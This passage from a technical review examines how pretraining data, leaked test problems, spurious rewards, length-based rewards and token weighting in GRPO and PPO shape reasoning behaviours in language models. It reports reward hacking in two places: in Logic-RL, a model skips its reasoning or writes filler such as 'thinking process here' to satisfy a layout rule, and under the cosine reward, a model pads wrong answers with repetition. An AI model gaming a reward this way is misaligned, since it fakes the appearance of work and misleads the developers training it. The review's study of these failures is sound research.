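| Solutions with all four behaviours but only wrong answers | The same as with correct answers |

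The placeholder text rules out the possibility that Llama only needed to get used to writing more. More surprisingly, the examples evidently didn't have to solve the puzzles, as long as they showed Llama how to drop a failed attempt and start another. The outcome reward could then strengthen the attempts that worked. The content of the examples may still have mattered, because a wrong solution can contain correct sums and a sensible order of attempts.

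When Llama had learned all four behaviours, reinforcement learning strengthened backtracking and verification and weakened backward chaining and subgoal setting. When Llama had learned backtracking and only one of the two weakened behaviours, that behaviour persisted. Whether a behaviour lasts under a given reward therefore depends partly on which other behaviours the model has learned.

Priming could also weaken reasoning behaviours. After being trained to imitate empty chains of thought, Qwen stopped exploring the behaviours it had shown without priming. Similarly, Mistral 24B checked less after being trained to imitate short solutions.

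All of these examples came from the game that the models then trained on. For a broader test, Gandhi and colleagues used Qwen2.5-32B to classify 200,000 documents from two collections of ordinary mathematical text, OpenWebMath and FineMath, and found that backtracking and verification were rare even there. They then selected OpenWebMath documents that contained the behaviours, along with a control set that had hardly any, and had Qwen2.5-32B rewrite both sets as questions, thoughts and answers. Each set had 8.3 million tokens, about half a millionth of DeepSeek-V3-Base's pretraining data.

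After further pretraining on the first set, Llama learned Countdown about as well as Qwen did. After the control set, it improved only a little. The same model had rewritten both sets in the same format, so Llama cannot have gained merely from reading text in Qwen's style. The design does not rule out that documents whose authors check their work also differ from other documents in subject or difficulty. Still, the two interventions together are good evidence that the starting behaviours caused most of the gap between these two models. Repeated attempts help in Countdown, but Gandhi and colleagues expect other tasks to depend on other behaviours.

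### Rewards that ignore the right answer

Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, asked how much of a gain could come from pretraining alone. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO for 300 steps and replaced the usual reward with progressively worse ones. The model scored 49.4% on MATH-500 before GRPO training.

| An answer earned 1 point if | Gain on MATH-500 (points) |
|---|---|
| It was correct | 29.1 |
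| It matched the most common of 64 earlier answers by the same model | 27.1 |
| It matched a wrong answer that the model often gave | 24.1 |
| A virtual coin came up heads | 21.4 |
| It contained anything in a box | 13.8 |

The coin flip was independent of the answer, yet rewarding the model this way produced almost three quarters of the gain from correct rewards. By contrast, Llama models and OLMo models, whose training data is public, stayed flat or got worse under most of the uninformative rewards. The OLMo models improved substantially only when correct answers were rewarded. The smaller Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B began to benefit from random rewards only after about 100 steps, and gained just 4.9 points on the AMC competition problems. Shao and colleagues suspect that larger models retain more knowledge from pretraining that training with random rewards can bring out.

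Much of the gain came with one habit, called code reasoning, in which the model writes Python code in its answer without being able to run it. Before training, 65.0% of Qwen2.5-Math-7B's answers to MATH-500 contained Python code. In one answer, the model wrote a program to calculate the distance between two points, then wrote the correct output, 10.816653826391969, itself. Answers with code were right 60.9% of the time and answers without it 28.0%. (A table in the same paper gives 35.0% for answers without code, but only 28.0% fits the overall score.) Under the box and wrong-answer rewards, code reasoning rose to around 90% of answers within 15 steps. Under random rewards it rose more slowly and reached 95.6%.

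If both success rates had stayed the same, a rise in code reasoning from 65.0% to 95.6% would have lifted overall accuracy to 59.5%. This gain of about 10 points is roughly half the gain from random rewards. The rest must have come from something else, such as less repetition, which Shao and colleagues also mention.

They tested the habit by making each answer begin with "Let's solve this using Python." Without any training, this raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score from 49.4% to 64.4% and Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B's from 36.2% to 60.4%, but lowered Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's from 36.8% to 15.2%. When the researchers withheld the reward for boxed answers from those containing Python, the gain from that reward vanished. The gain from rewarding wrong answers remained on MATH-500 under the same restriction, though it shrank on harder tests, so code cannot be the whole explanation.

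The general-purpose Qwen2.5-7B is the same size as Qwen2.5-Math-7B and comes from the same company. It wrote code even more often, in 92.2% of its answers, but it was right less often with code (39.9%) than without (61.5%). Training with correct rewards made it use code less, and problems on which it switched from code to ordinary language accounted for 93.9% of its average gain. The same reward made Qwen2.5-Math-7B use code more, and the largest share of its gain, 58.3%, came from problems on which it switched from ordinary language to code.

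Qwen2.5-Math-7B also behaved differently when trained with correct rewards rather than random ones. Its use of code first rose, then fell to 237 of the 500 answers by step 150, while overall accuracy reached 78.2%. The model was getting better at solving problems in ordinary language, which the random reward did not specifically reinforce.

### How a random reward can favour common habits

If the reward is a coin toss, a token is as likely to get a positive advantage as a negative one, and on average the pushes should cancel. Shao and colleagues trace the imbalance to GRPO's clip. In practice, GRPO applies the clip to each token's ratio *r* of current to original probability. A positive advantage stops pushing once *r* exceeds 1 + ε, and a negative one stops once *r* falls below 1 − ε. With random rewards, the average push on the token's probability is therefore

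$$G(r)=\begin{cases}+\mu & r<1-\epsilon\\[2pt] 0 & 1-\epsilon\le r\le 1+\epsilon\\[2pt] -\mu & r>1+\epsilon\end{cases}$$

where μ is a positive number. For a token of middling probability, these pushes balance. With ε = 0.2, a token that started at 50% gets an upward push below 40% and a downward push above 60%. A token that started at 85%, an example from a later paper by Wu, Zhang and colleagues, would get its downward push only above 102%, which no probability can reach. Only the upward push remains. The same holds for every token above 1/1.2, or about 83%. Random rewards therefore tend to make a model surer of what it was already likely to write.

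The clip matters only if the model changes between sampling an answer and learning from it, because otherwise *r* is exactly 1. Shao and colleagues tested the clip's effect by switching it off in the code in some runs and making only one update per batch of answers in others. With either change, random rewards produced no reliable gain over 650 steps, although individual runs without the clip sometimes improved or got worse by chance.

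The clip can spread a habit because it is already common, whereas in the illustration at the beginning, checking spread only if it raised the expected reward. The clip cannot easily explain the spread of habits that start out rare. Verification and backtracking rose from almost nothing in Mistral 24B, so the outcome reward remains the better explanation for them. If a model often checks its work before training, a further rise in checking is weaker evidence that the reward caused it.

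The first version of the paper, from June 2025, left the exact mechanism open. In the February 2026 revision, Shao and colleagues make clipping the main explanation and say that such gains "do not reflect genuine capability improvements". The conference version of *Spurious Rewards* recommends that future studies run a meaningless reward as a control, which would also help with behaviour counts. An unrelated prompt can also serve as a control, and it takes even less compute because it needs no training. *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, a follow-up post, reports that a prompt unrelated to the task gave Qwen a 19.4% improvement on MATH-500 over its default prompt.

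### Leaked test problems

Another possible explanation for Qwen's gains is that its training data contained the test problems. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, gave models the first 60% of each problem and let them continue. The table shows how often each model reproduced the rest word for word.

| Model | MATH-500 | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | LiveMathBench (May 2025) |
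|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 54.6% | 20.0% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 21.2% | 13.3% | 0% | 0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 3.8% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Qwen2.5-Math-7B also gave the right answer to 53.6% of these unfinished MATH-500 problems, compared with 2.4% for Llama. On LiveMathBench, which was released after the Qwen2.5 models, Qwen scored 2.0% and Llama 1.0%. This is very strong evidence that MATH-500 problems were in Qwen's pretraining text. The results of *Spurious Rewards* are consistent with this. Random and wrong-answer rewards each added 10.2 points on AIME 2024, but on AIME 2025, whose problems were written after the models finished pretraining, the uninformative rewards changed scores by between −0.4 and +4.5 points.

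Wu and colleagues then built problems that no model could have memorised. Their RandomCalculation set contains arithmetic expressions made of random numbers and operations. The answers are long decimals, such as 8586.00036544592, so a right-or-wrong reward would almost never pay out. The researchers instead gave partial credit for closeness, where *a* is the model's answer and *b* the true one:

$$R=1-0.5\,\min(|a-b|,1)-0.5\,\min\!\left(\frac{|a-b|}{|b|+\epsilon},\,1\right)$$

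Here ε only prevents division by zero. An answer of 100.2 instead of 100 earns about 0.90, while 150 instead of 100 earns 0.25. One set of training runs used 700 problems with five steps each, and a separate set used 700 with ten. Accurate rewards steadily improved Qwen2.5-Math-7B until it did better than the best of 16 attempts by the model before this training. Random rewards brought marginal, unstable gains that faded on the ten-step problems, and rewarding wrong answers quickly ruined its performance.

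Wu and colleagues conclude that random rewards helped the model retrieve memorised answers. In their account, once the model had learned the expected format, the clip favoured answers it already gave with high probability. The leak is well established, but their clean test doesn't fully separate this account from code reasoning. The test uses written-out sums, which leave little choice of method, so there may have been no better habit for random rewards to bring out. Shao and colleagues also found that Qwen2.5-Math-7B could still solve well-known problems with the numbers changed, which suggests that it had memorised methods as well as answers. Memorisation and code reasoning are compatible explanations, since a web page with a leaked problem may well include a solution in code.

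Later papers have not settled the matter. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) argues that clipped training on random rewards mainly changes entropy, meaning how widely the model spreads its probability over possible tokens. The researchers believe that their training problems were absent from Qwen2.5-Math's data, but Wu and colleagues' objection concerns the test problems. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) identifies layers in the network that appear to switch it from reasoning to recall. For these tests, the paper counts a question as leaked if the model got it wrong before training and right afterwards, but a question that the model solved by changing its method would also meet that criterion.

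The leak makes every gain that a Qwen2.5 model shows on MATH-500 or AIME 2024 less convincing, including many of those in SimpleRL-Zoo and Open-Reasoner-Zero. It affects the Countdown results much less, because those puzzles use arbitrary numbers. It also cannot explain all of Qwen's advantage over Llama. With accurate rewards on the clean arithmetic problems, Qwen beat the best of its own 16 earlier attempts, while Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct never did.

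### Two sizes pretrained on the same known text

Qwen's pretraining data are not public, so nobody outside the company can look up what the model had read. Zhao, Meterez and colleagues (2025), in *Echo Chamber*, avoided the problem by pretraining their own models from scratch, with 150 million and 1 billion parameters. Nearly all the models read the same two collections of mathematical text and code. The researchers then added solved problems from up to three sources, each with its own recognisable style:

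- TinyGSM has 12.3 million problems at the level of GSM8K, with solutions by GPT-3.5. Each solution is a Python function with a fixed name.
- OpenMathInstruct1 has 1.8 million problems, and its solutions contain Python code between special tags.
- OpenMathInstruct2 has 14 million problems, with solutions in ordinary language by a Llama model with 405 billion parameters.

For an invented problem about someone who buys four boxes of six pens and gives away five pens, a solution in TinyGSM's style would look like this:

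```python
def simple_math_problem():
    pens_bought = 4 * 6
    pens_given_away = 5
    result = pens_bought - pens_given_away
    return result
```

A solution in ordinary language would read:

> Four boxes of six pens make 4 × 6 = 24 pens. After giving away 5, she has 24 − 5 = 19.

The Python version never states the answer. The researchers score it by running the code, so the model only has to set up the calculation. When the model writes in ordinary language, it also has to carry out the calculation.

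Zhao and colleagues then trained the models on GSM8K problems, mostly with PPO and a pure outcome reward, so style was not rewarded directly. Each source's style was recognisable in the models' outputs, which let them track the share of each style throughout training.

In almost every run, one style took over and the others nearly disappeared. With all three sources in the mixture, the 150-million-parameter model wrote almost only TinyGSM code before it had gone through the training problems once. Its accuracy rose fastest during the same period. Models of both sizes settled on one style, but they did not settle on the same one:

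| Solved problems in the pretraining text | Style after RL, 150 million parameters | Style after RL, 1 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| TinyGSM, OpenMathInstruct1 and OpenMathInstruct2 | TinyGSM code | Ordinary language |
| TinyGSM and OpenMathInstruct2 | TinyGSM code | Ordinary language |
| TinyGSM and four copies of OpenMathInstruct1 | TinyGSM code | OpenMathInstruct1 code |

Within each row, the pretraining mixture, reward and training problems are the same, and only model size differs. No other experiment covered so far isolates the effect of size on behaviour this cleanly. In SimpleRL-Zoo, the prompts and problems varied along with size.

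Zhao and colleagues suggest that the larger model is better able to answer correctly in ordinary language, while the small one relies on simple, predictable code. The way they score code supports this, since a small model that makes arithmetic mistakes has more to gain from leaving the arithmetic to Python. But when the mixture included all three sources, the larger model used ordinary language least often before reinforcement learning, and its TinyGSM answers were more accurate. Reinforcement learning may have favoured ordinary language because that style had more room to improve, which measurements taken beforehand would not show.

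The small models were easier to predict, as they usually moved to the style that was already the most accurate. After pretraining on TinyGSM and four copies of OpenMathInstruct1, the small model wrote 62% of its answers in the OpenMathInstruct1 style and 28% in the TinyGSM style, but reinforcement learning moved it to the more accurate TinyGSM style. With eight copies, the starting shares were similar and the TinyGSM style was again more accurate, but the model moved to the OpenMathInstruct1 style. It ended up less accurate than with four copies, and its accuracy fell towards the end of training. Zhao and colleagues call this a failure of reinforcement learning. It also complicates the idea that pretraining matters through the starting frequency of each behaviour, because the extra copies changed which style became dominant while leaving the starting frequencies about the same.

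Training also reinforced details unrelated to correctness. As a small model pretrained only on TinyGSM became more accurate under PPO, it converged on one kind of quotation mark around the problem description.

### What the KL coefficient changed

Zhao and colleagues repeated some of the small-model runs with different strengths of the KL penalty. At a coefficient of 0.001, their usual setting, one style took over almost completely. Accuracy on a single try rose, but pass@64 fell slightly by the end of training. Removing the penalty changed these results very little.

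With the coefficient at 0.01, the TinyGSM style still became dominant, but the model continued to give some answers in ordinary language. Single-try accuracy was about the same as before, and pass@64 no longer fell. Keeping a second style probably helps over 64 tries because it may solve some problems that the dominant style does not. The coefficient changed how fully one style replaced the others but had little effect on which style became dominant.

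With GRPO, the TinyGSM style became dominant even at a coefficient of 0.01. Zhao and colleagues think this is because their GRPO code puts the penalty in the loss, while their PPO code subtracts it from the reward. The same coefficient can therefore restrain the two algorithms differently. GRPO was also less stable, and accuracy often collapsed temporarily as the model switched styles.

These results matter for SimpleRL-Zoo, where Zeng and colleagues used a penalty ten times stronger for their largest models. That could make those models' behaviour look more stable than it is. The penalty is unlikely to be the main reason for the stability seen in that study, because Mistral 24B changed the most of any model despite the stronger penalty, while Qwen2.5-7B hardly changed under the weaker one.

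### How far to trust such small models

For all three mixtures in the table, the style favoured at 150 million parameters differed from the one favoured at 1 billion, though one style took over at each size. Zhao and colleagues describe small models as useful for the scientific side of reinforcement learning, which seems about right. Researchers can use them to see what kind of change occurs and trace it to its source in the pretraining text, but small models are poor guides to which behaviour a larger model will adopt.

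The models in *Echo Chamber* are also much smaller than those in the rest of the debate. R1-Zero has 671 times as many parameters as the larger of the two. The styles in *Echo Chamber* are complete formats that exclude each other, so an answer written as Python functions can't also be written in ordinary language, whereas a single solution can combine checking, backtracking and subgoals. Reasoning behaviours may therefore be less likely to displace each other as completely as the formats did. Many answers to GSM8K's simple problems also need no change of approach.

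Tests on harder problems suggest that the effects go beyond format. After training on GSM8K alone, the 1-billion-parameter model whose pretraining included all three sources of solved problems rose from 33.4% to 43.8% on MATH-500, while the one whose pretraining included only TinyGSM rose from 4.8% to 9.6%. Both OpenMathInstruct collections include problems modelled on the MATH training set, so the first model had already trained on similar material. On AIME problems from 2022 to 2024, single-try accuracy barely changed for any model.

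### Preparing a model for reinforcement learning

If so much depends on pretraining, developers can add material before reinforcement learning begins, in a stage called mid-training. It resembles pretraining but uses a smaller, carefully chosen body of text. *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) studies all three stages using artificial problems. Because these problems are built from explicit elementary operations, a program can check every step and the researchers know exactly what the model has seen.

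In these experiments, reinforcement learning could extend a skill to a rarely seen kind of context only if pretraining had included some examples of that context. A small amount was enough, just as a rare behaviour could still spread in the opening illustration. With the same total computation, mid-training followed by reinforcement learning did 10.8% better than reinforcement learning alone on hard problems unlike those in training. A developer with a limited budget may therefore do better to spend part of the reinforcement learning money on mid-training.

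*OctoThinker* applies the same idea to Llama at a realistic scale. In its preliminary runs, Llama tended to announce an answer too early during reinforcement learning and to repeat itself, while Qwen models improved much more readily. The researchers continued Llama's training on 200 billion tokens of high-quality text at a constant learning rate, a stage known as mid-training. They then lowered the learning rate and trained three versions, one with short worked solutions, one with long ones and one with both. According to *OctoThinker*, this made Llama a suitable base for reinforcement learning. In related tests with up to 100 billion tokens, more mid-training led to better results after reinforcement learning.

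The 200 billion tokens are about 24,000 times the 8.3 million that Gandhi and colleagues used to bring Llama up to Qwen's level on Countdown. The difference in purpose probably explains most of this gap. Countdown requires simple arithmetic and repeated attempts, so a small amount of text that demonstrates retrying may be enough. General mathematics also requires knowledge and methods, which a model cannot learn from a few thousand examples of backtracking.

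More examples of long reasoning do not always help, either. *OctoThinker* found that long worked solutions in mid-training made the later reinforcement learning unstable, even though such solutions are the obvious place for a model to learn to check its work and change its approach.

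## Changing the reward while the model stays the same

If two copies of one model behave differently after training with different rewards, pretraining cannot be the whole explanation. Several research groups have tested this, some by changing the reward and others by keeping the reward and changing how much weight the training algorithm gives each token.

### A reward that depends on length

Yeo, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs*, worked mainly with Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-Math-7B. They first fine-tuned both models on long solutions by QwQ-32B-Preview, so the models had seen many examples of checking and changing approach before reinforcement learning. They then trained the models with PPO on MATH problems, giving 1 point for a correct answer. Both models' solutions grew longer until many reached the limit of about 16,000 tokens. A solution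 that reaches the limit usually has no final answer, so accuracy fell, in some runs to almost zero.

To control this growth, Yeo and colleagues made the reward depend on length. A correct answer always earns more than a wrong one. Among correct answers, shorter ones earn more. Among wrong answers, longer ones lose less, which is meant to make the model think for longer when it is likely to fail. A cosine curve connects the two ends of each scale:

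$$R(L)=r_L+\tfrac{1}{2}\,(r_0-r_L)\left(1+\cos\frac{\pi L}{L_{\max}}\right)$$

Here *L* is the length of the solution and *L*_max is the limit. The reward starts at *r*₀ for a very short solution and ends at *r*_L for one just under the limit. In the main runs, *r*₀ and *r*_L were 2 and 1 for correct answers and −10 and 0 for wrong ones. A solution that reached the limit scored −10.

The last column of the table, calculated from these values, gives the probability of being right at which stopping has an expected reward of zero.

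| Share of the limit used | Correct answer | Wrong answer | Break-even probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost none | 2.00 | −10.00 | 83% |
| 25% | 1.85 | −8.54 | 82% |
| 50% | 1.50 | −5.00 | 77% |
| 75% | 1.15 | −1.46 | 56% |
| Just under the limit | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0% |
| At the limit | −10.00 | −10.00 | none |

Yeo and colleagues describe the effect as trained risk aversion, because the model has to be fairly sure of an answer before stopping is worthwhile. They also tried larger rewards for correct answers. When the reward falls from 6 to 5 points as the solution gets longer, the break-even probability halfway to the limit is 48%, and when it falls from 10 to 9 points, the probability is 34%. The lower the reward for correct answers, the longer the solutions became, as this account predicts. When they reversed the scale, so that longer correct answers earned more, solutions became much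 longer and the model finished within the limit less often.

With the main settings, the cosine reward kept length and training accuracy much steadier than the plain reward did, and Llama scored better on the tests when trained with it. Both runs started from the same fine-tuned model, so the difference is good evidence that the reward controls length.

After enough training, the model learned to raise its reward on hard questions by filling its solutions with repetition. A wrong answer that uses 25% of the limit scores −8.54, and one that uses 75% scores −1.46, so padding can add about seven points even if it brings the model no closer to the solution. As its solutions got longer, the model also seemed to explore less. It used the word "alternatively" less often, and Yeo and colleagues treat this word as a rough measure of branching, meaning that the model tries another approach.

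The remedy was another penalty, which deducted 0.05 points for each token in the repeat whenever a 40-token sequence occurred a second time. Copying a 200-token paragraph therefore reduced the reward by 10 points, the most the length scale could give a wrong answer. Solutions became shorter and test scores rose.

*Gazal-R1* (2025) applied the cosine reward to a medical model and interprets the gradual lengthening of its answers as a sign of more thorough reasoning. But this reward gives longer wrong answers a higher score than shorter ones, so the lengthening alone is weak evidence of more thorough reasoning.

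### Strict layout rules in Logic-RL

*Logic-RL* trained a 7-billion-parameter model on fewer than 5,000 puzzles about knights, who always tell the truth, and knaves, who always lie. In one puzzle, Zoey says that Oliver is not a knight, and Oliver says that he is a knight if and only if Zoey is a knave. If Zoey were a knight, Oliver would be a knave, but then his claim would be true, which is impossible for a knave. Zoey must therefore be a knave, and since her claim is false, Oliver is a knight.

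The model had to put its reasoning between one pair of tags and its answer between another. It easily exploited the first versions of this rule by skipping the reasoning, moving it into the answer, guessing repeatedly, or writing a phrase such as "thinking process here" instead of reasoning. The researchers tightened the rule each time, until every tag had to appear exactly once and in the right order, with real reasoning between the first pair.

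*Logic-RL* gave 1 point for correct layout and −1 for incorrect layout. It added 2 points for a correct answer, −1.5 for a wrong one, and −2 for a missing or unreadable one. A wrong answer in the correct layout therefore scored −0.5 in total, while an answer in an incorrect layout that the checker could not read scored −3. This is harsher than the −1 format penalty that destabilised Llama in SimpleRL-Zoo, but *Logic-RL* started from an instruction-tuned model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct-1M, which could probably follow the layout much more easily.

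Average accuracy on the puzzles rose from 19% to 89%, and solutions grew from about 500 to 2,000 tokens over the first 1,000 steps. The model also solved more competition problems, with a relative gain of 125% on AIME, although it had trained only on puzzles. The researchers found that the model hesitated, checked earlier statements, tested both possibilities and summarised what it had established so far.

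They attribute these behaviours to reinforcement learning because the training set contained no solutions of this kind. However, they already saw self-reflection, exploration and verification by step 10, when the model had trained on at most about 80 puzzles. That is very early for a new skill to develop, and the instruction-tuned model could easily have had these habits already. The puzzles also encourage them, because the natural way to solve one is to assume that somebody is a knight and look for a contradiction. The study does not show that strict layout rules produce verification, because it did not compare how often the model checked its work on the same puzzles under looser rules.

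*Logic-RL* also compared two runs. In one, solutions became slightly shorter while accuracy improved markedly. In the other, solutions grew steadily longer with no gain in accuracy. Longer solutions are therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for higher accuracy, but the runs differed in settings and puzzle difficulty, so it is unclear what made one succeed.

### What to do with an answer that is cut off

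With a plain reward, a solution that reaches the length limit scores the same as a wrong one, even if its reasoning was sound up to that point. *DAPO* suggests that this may confuse training. It trained Qwen2.5-32B with a reward of 1 for correct answers and −1 for all others, and at first left unfinished solutions out of the update. The score on AIME 2024 rose from 30% to 36%.

They then added a penalty that grows gradually near the limit:

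$$R_{\text{length}}(L)=\begin{cases}0 & L\le 16{,}384\\[2pt] -\dfrac{L-16{,}384}{4{,}096} & 16{,}384<L\le 20{,}480\\[4pt] -1 & L>20{,}480\end{cases}$$

A correct solution of 18,432 tokens, halfway through the penalty zone, scores 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. One that finishes exactly at the limit scores 0, which is still higher than the −1 for a short wrong answer. The penalty raised the AIME score from 38% to 41%. The team added it after another technique, and the size of each gain may depend on the order in which the techniques were added.

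DAPO's penalty gives long wrong answers a lower reward than short ones, while the cosine reward gives them a higher one. Yet both groups report an improvement. Both designs deliberately handle solutions that reach the length limit, and this may matter more than exactly how the reward varies with length.

*DAPO* also reports that checking and reflection were virtually absent early in training and appeared later. In one example, the model has to find how many of 900 residents own all four items on a list. It calculates 54.75, rejects this because the number must be whole, and switches to another method. This is a better example of self-correction than R1-Zero's "aha moment" because the first result was actually wrong (the correct answer is 73). The published excerpt ends before the second result.

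The claim that such reasoning was absent at first is less well supported. *DAPO* gives examples but no counts, and two other groups (Chen, Min and colleagues; Zeng and colleagues) found reflective words or verification in the same base model before training. The *DAPO* team also trained this model under half a dozen settings, but the paper compares those runs only on accuracy, length and similar measures. Comparing how often the model backtracked in each run would have tested the reward's influence directly.

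### Weighting the same reward differently

Training can favour long answers even if the reward never mentions length, because the usual form of GRPO averages the training signal within each answer. Suppose a group of four rollouts has one short and one long correct answer, and one short and one long wrong answer. The correct answers have an advantage of +1 and the wrong ones −1. The next table shows the training signal on each token, ignoring clipping. The last column follows *DAPO*, which divides by the total number of tokens in the group.

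| Rollout | Averaged within each answer | Every token counts equally |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, 100 tokens | +0.00250 | +0.00045 |
| Correct, 1,000 tokens | +0.00025 | +0.00045 |
| Wrong, 100 tokens | −0.00250 | −0.00045 |
| Wrong, 1,000 tokens | −0.00025 | −0.00045 |

The tenfold gap between the two wrong answers is the bias described earlier. The same gap exists between correct answers, so training favours the short ones most.

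The divisor is not formally part of the reward, which still depends only on correctness, but it determines how the reward is spread across tokens. A model trained this way can reduce its penalty per token by making wrong answers longer. The reward function alone doesn't explain this growth in length.

In *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, Liu and colleagues call their correction Dr. GRPO ("GRPO done right"). When they tested it on Qwen2.5-1.5B, answers at first lengthened under both ordinary GRPO and Dr. GRPO as the reward rose. After the improvement slowed, answers kept lengthening under ordinary GRPO but largely stopped lengthening under Dr. GRPO. The divisor cannot explain the early growth, since it also occurred with the correction.

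A similar comparison with Llama-3.2-3B, after extra pretraining on mathematics, shows how misleading the bias can be. Under ordinary GRPO, accuracy and response length rose together, as if the model were learning to reason at length. With the correction, accuracy still rose but length grew much less.

The same problem affects some early copies of R1-Zero. PPO as defined does not divide by an answer's length, but Liu and colleagues found this division in the code of five open projects, including the first SimpleRL and Open-Reasoner-Zero. It may therefore have caused part of the growth in length that both projects reported. It is unlikely to explain all of the growth, since SimpleRL-Zoo weighted every token equally and answers still grew longer in nine of its ten models.

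Other groups have confirmed that wrong answers drive the effect. *RL in Name Only?* (2025) found that a model trained on both right and wrong answers wrote longer solutions than one trained only on right answers. *Dissecting Long-Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Models* (2025) repeated its comparison of the two kinds of training signal with the correction in place and found the same performance trends, which suggests that the bias affects length more than accuracy. In *DAPO*, too, weighting tokens equally raised the AIME score by only one point, although it made training more stable. A practical guide, *What Broke & Why* (2026), still recommends Dr. GRPO when answers grow longer without becoming more accurate. A later experiment tests such weightings on a model with 104 billion parameters.

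Dr. GRPO also stops dividing by the standard deviation of the rewards because, Liu and colleagues argue, the division gives extra weight to very easy and very hard questions. But under Bay and Yearick's formula, even with the division, a group of 16 answers with only one correct moves the model just 48% as strongly as an evenly split group. Removing the division changes the multiplier from σ to σ² and lowers that figure to 23%, so a small model that seldom succeeds would learn even less from its rare successes.

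### Do small models need an elaborate reward?

Most recent recipes for small models combine several of these techniques. He, Qu and colleagues (2025), in *JustRL*, tested whether they are necessary. They trained two 1.5-billion-parameter models using GRPO with eight rollouts per question, rewarded only correctness, and kept all settings fixed throughout. They did not penalise length or KL divergence, or select problems by difficulty. They borrowed only one refinement from *DAPO*, a slightly higher upper clipping limit, which lets rare tokens become more likely a little faster. For a token with a probability of 1%, the ceiling rises from 1.2% to 1.28%.

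| Starting model | Average on nine mathematics tests before | After | Best complete result from a more elaborate recipe |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 37.7 | 54.9 | 53.1 (ProRL-V2) |
| OpenMath-Nemotron-1.5B | 56.7 | 64.3 | 63.8 (QuestA) |

He and colleagues estimate that their simple recipe needed about half as much computation as either competitor. That estimate assumes the competitors discarded half of their samples as too easy or too hard, but even without this assumption the recipe would need about the same amount or less. Each run still occupied 32 GPUs for around 15 days.

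They also tested two common changes on the first model. With a length penalty like *DAPO*'s over the last 4,000 tokens, accuracy on AIME 2024 levelled off at 50% instead of 55%. When they also switched to a more lenient checker that rejects fewer correct answers, accuracy levelled off at 45%. In both cases the model's choice of words became much more predictable, and He and colleagues think it settled on shorter solutions before it had explored enough. They never tried the lenient checker without the penalty, so its separate effect is unknown.

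The same kind of penalty had helped in *DAPO*. The results may differ because answers came closer to the length limit in some studies than in others. JustRL's first model began with solutions of 7,000 to 8,000 tokens and, without any penalty, shortened them to between 4,000 and 5,000 within 1,000 steps. The limit was 15,000, so the penalty would have mainly affected unusually long attempts, perhaps those on the hardest problems. Yeo and colleagues' models were reaching their length limit when the cosine reward helped. *RPO* (2026), which also found that a length-aware reward improved accuracy, trained distilled models with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters under a limit of only 4,096 tokens.

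The Open-RS models in *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Small LLMs* (2025) fit this pattern only partly. Their accuracy rose quickly in the first 50 to 100 steps and then declined, which the study links to the fixed length limit used in training. The cosine reward steadied answer length, but the best accuracy with it was lower than in a run that mixed easy and hard problems. JustRL's accuracy kept rising for more than 4,000 steps, so an early decline is not inevitable in a model of this size.

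JustRL is strong evidence that a small model can gain accuracy from a simple reward. It provides little evidence about whether reasoning behaviours emerge in a small model, because both starting models were distilled. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B had already learned to imitate R1's checks and changes of approach before JustRL began, and He and colleagues did not count how often it used them after training.

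Starting from a distilled model also gave JustRL enough correct answers to learn from. The average training reward rose from about −0.6 to about +0.4. If a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one −1, as in *DAPO*, those averages correspond to success rates of 20% and 70%. At a 20% success rate, about 83% of groups of eight rollouts would contain both right and wrong answers, assuming that all questions are equally hard. By comparison, the smallest base model in Tan and colleagues' study solved only 7% of its test problems even after training. A simple reward may suffice for JustRL because the model had already learned from imitation much of what it would otherwise need an elaborate recipe to learn.

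### Can a reward change backtracking without naming it?

A reward for correct answers does not reliably increase reflection by itself. Yeo and colleagues trained the base model Qwen2.5-Math-7B directly, following the setup of the first SimpleRL report. MATH-500 accuracy rose from 52.0% to 77.4%, but the words "recheck", "retry" and "alternatively" became no more common. Answers shortened and then grew again, though never beyond their original length. As the answers grew again, the model was also moving back towards the base model, so the researchers suspect that the KL penalty was restoring the old length.

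They think the model's size is the most likely reason that reflection did not spread, but they could not afford to train a 32-billion-parameter model to test this. *Inherited, Not Invented* later found that a 32-billion-parameter model also became far more accurate while hardly ever writing "wait", which makes this explanation less convincing.

The clearest case of a training signal changing backtracking comes from an experiment on reward timing. In PPO, a discount factor γ reduces the credit a token receives for later rewards, so a token 500 positions before the end receives γ⁵⁰⁰ of the final reward. Yeo and colleagues trained the same fine-tuned Llama model with a lower γ for the correctness reward, but kept γ at 0.99 for the repetition penalty.

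| Discount factor for correctness | Credit 500 tokens before the end | MATH-500 | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 57.8 | 3.8 |
| 0.999 | 61% | 55.2 | 1.7 |
| 0.99 | 0.7% | 47.9 | 0.2 |

As the discount factor fell, the model wrote "alternatively" more often and dropped approaches that did not immediately lead to an answer. At 0.99, it scored lower than it had before reinforcement learning, when its scores were 50.4% on MATH-500 and 3.5% on AIME. The researchers attribute this to the early steps of a long solution receiving almost no credit, so training did little to reinforce continuing with a method that would produce an answer only later.

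The discount changed how often the model appeared to backtrack, even though nothing in this signal refers to backtracking. The evidence is still narrow, because it rests on counts of one word in a model that had learned the habit from QwQ. The extra backtracking also made the model worse. The result concerns how credit is spread over a solution, which, like the divisor in GRPO, is separate from the reward function.

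In these experiments, changing the reward changed the model's output length, layout, stopping and repetition, sometimes in ways the researchers had not intended. None of the experiments shows the same for verification. To show that a reward can control verification without directly rewarding it, researchers would have to train copies of one base model under two different rewards of this kind, then compare how often the finished solutions contain a check and whether those checks catch mistakes.

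## Ring-Zero: the same training at 104 billion and one trillion parameters

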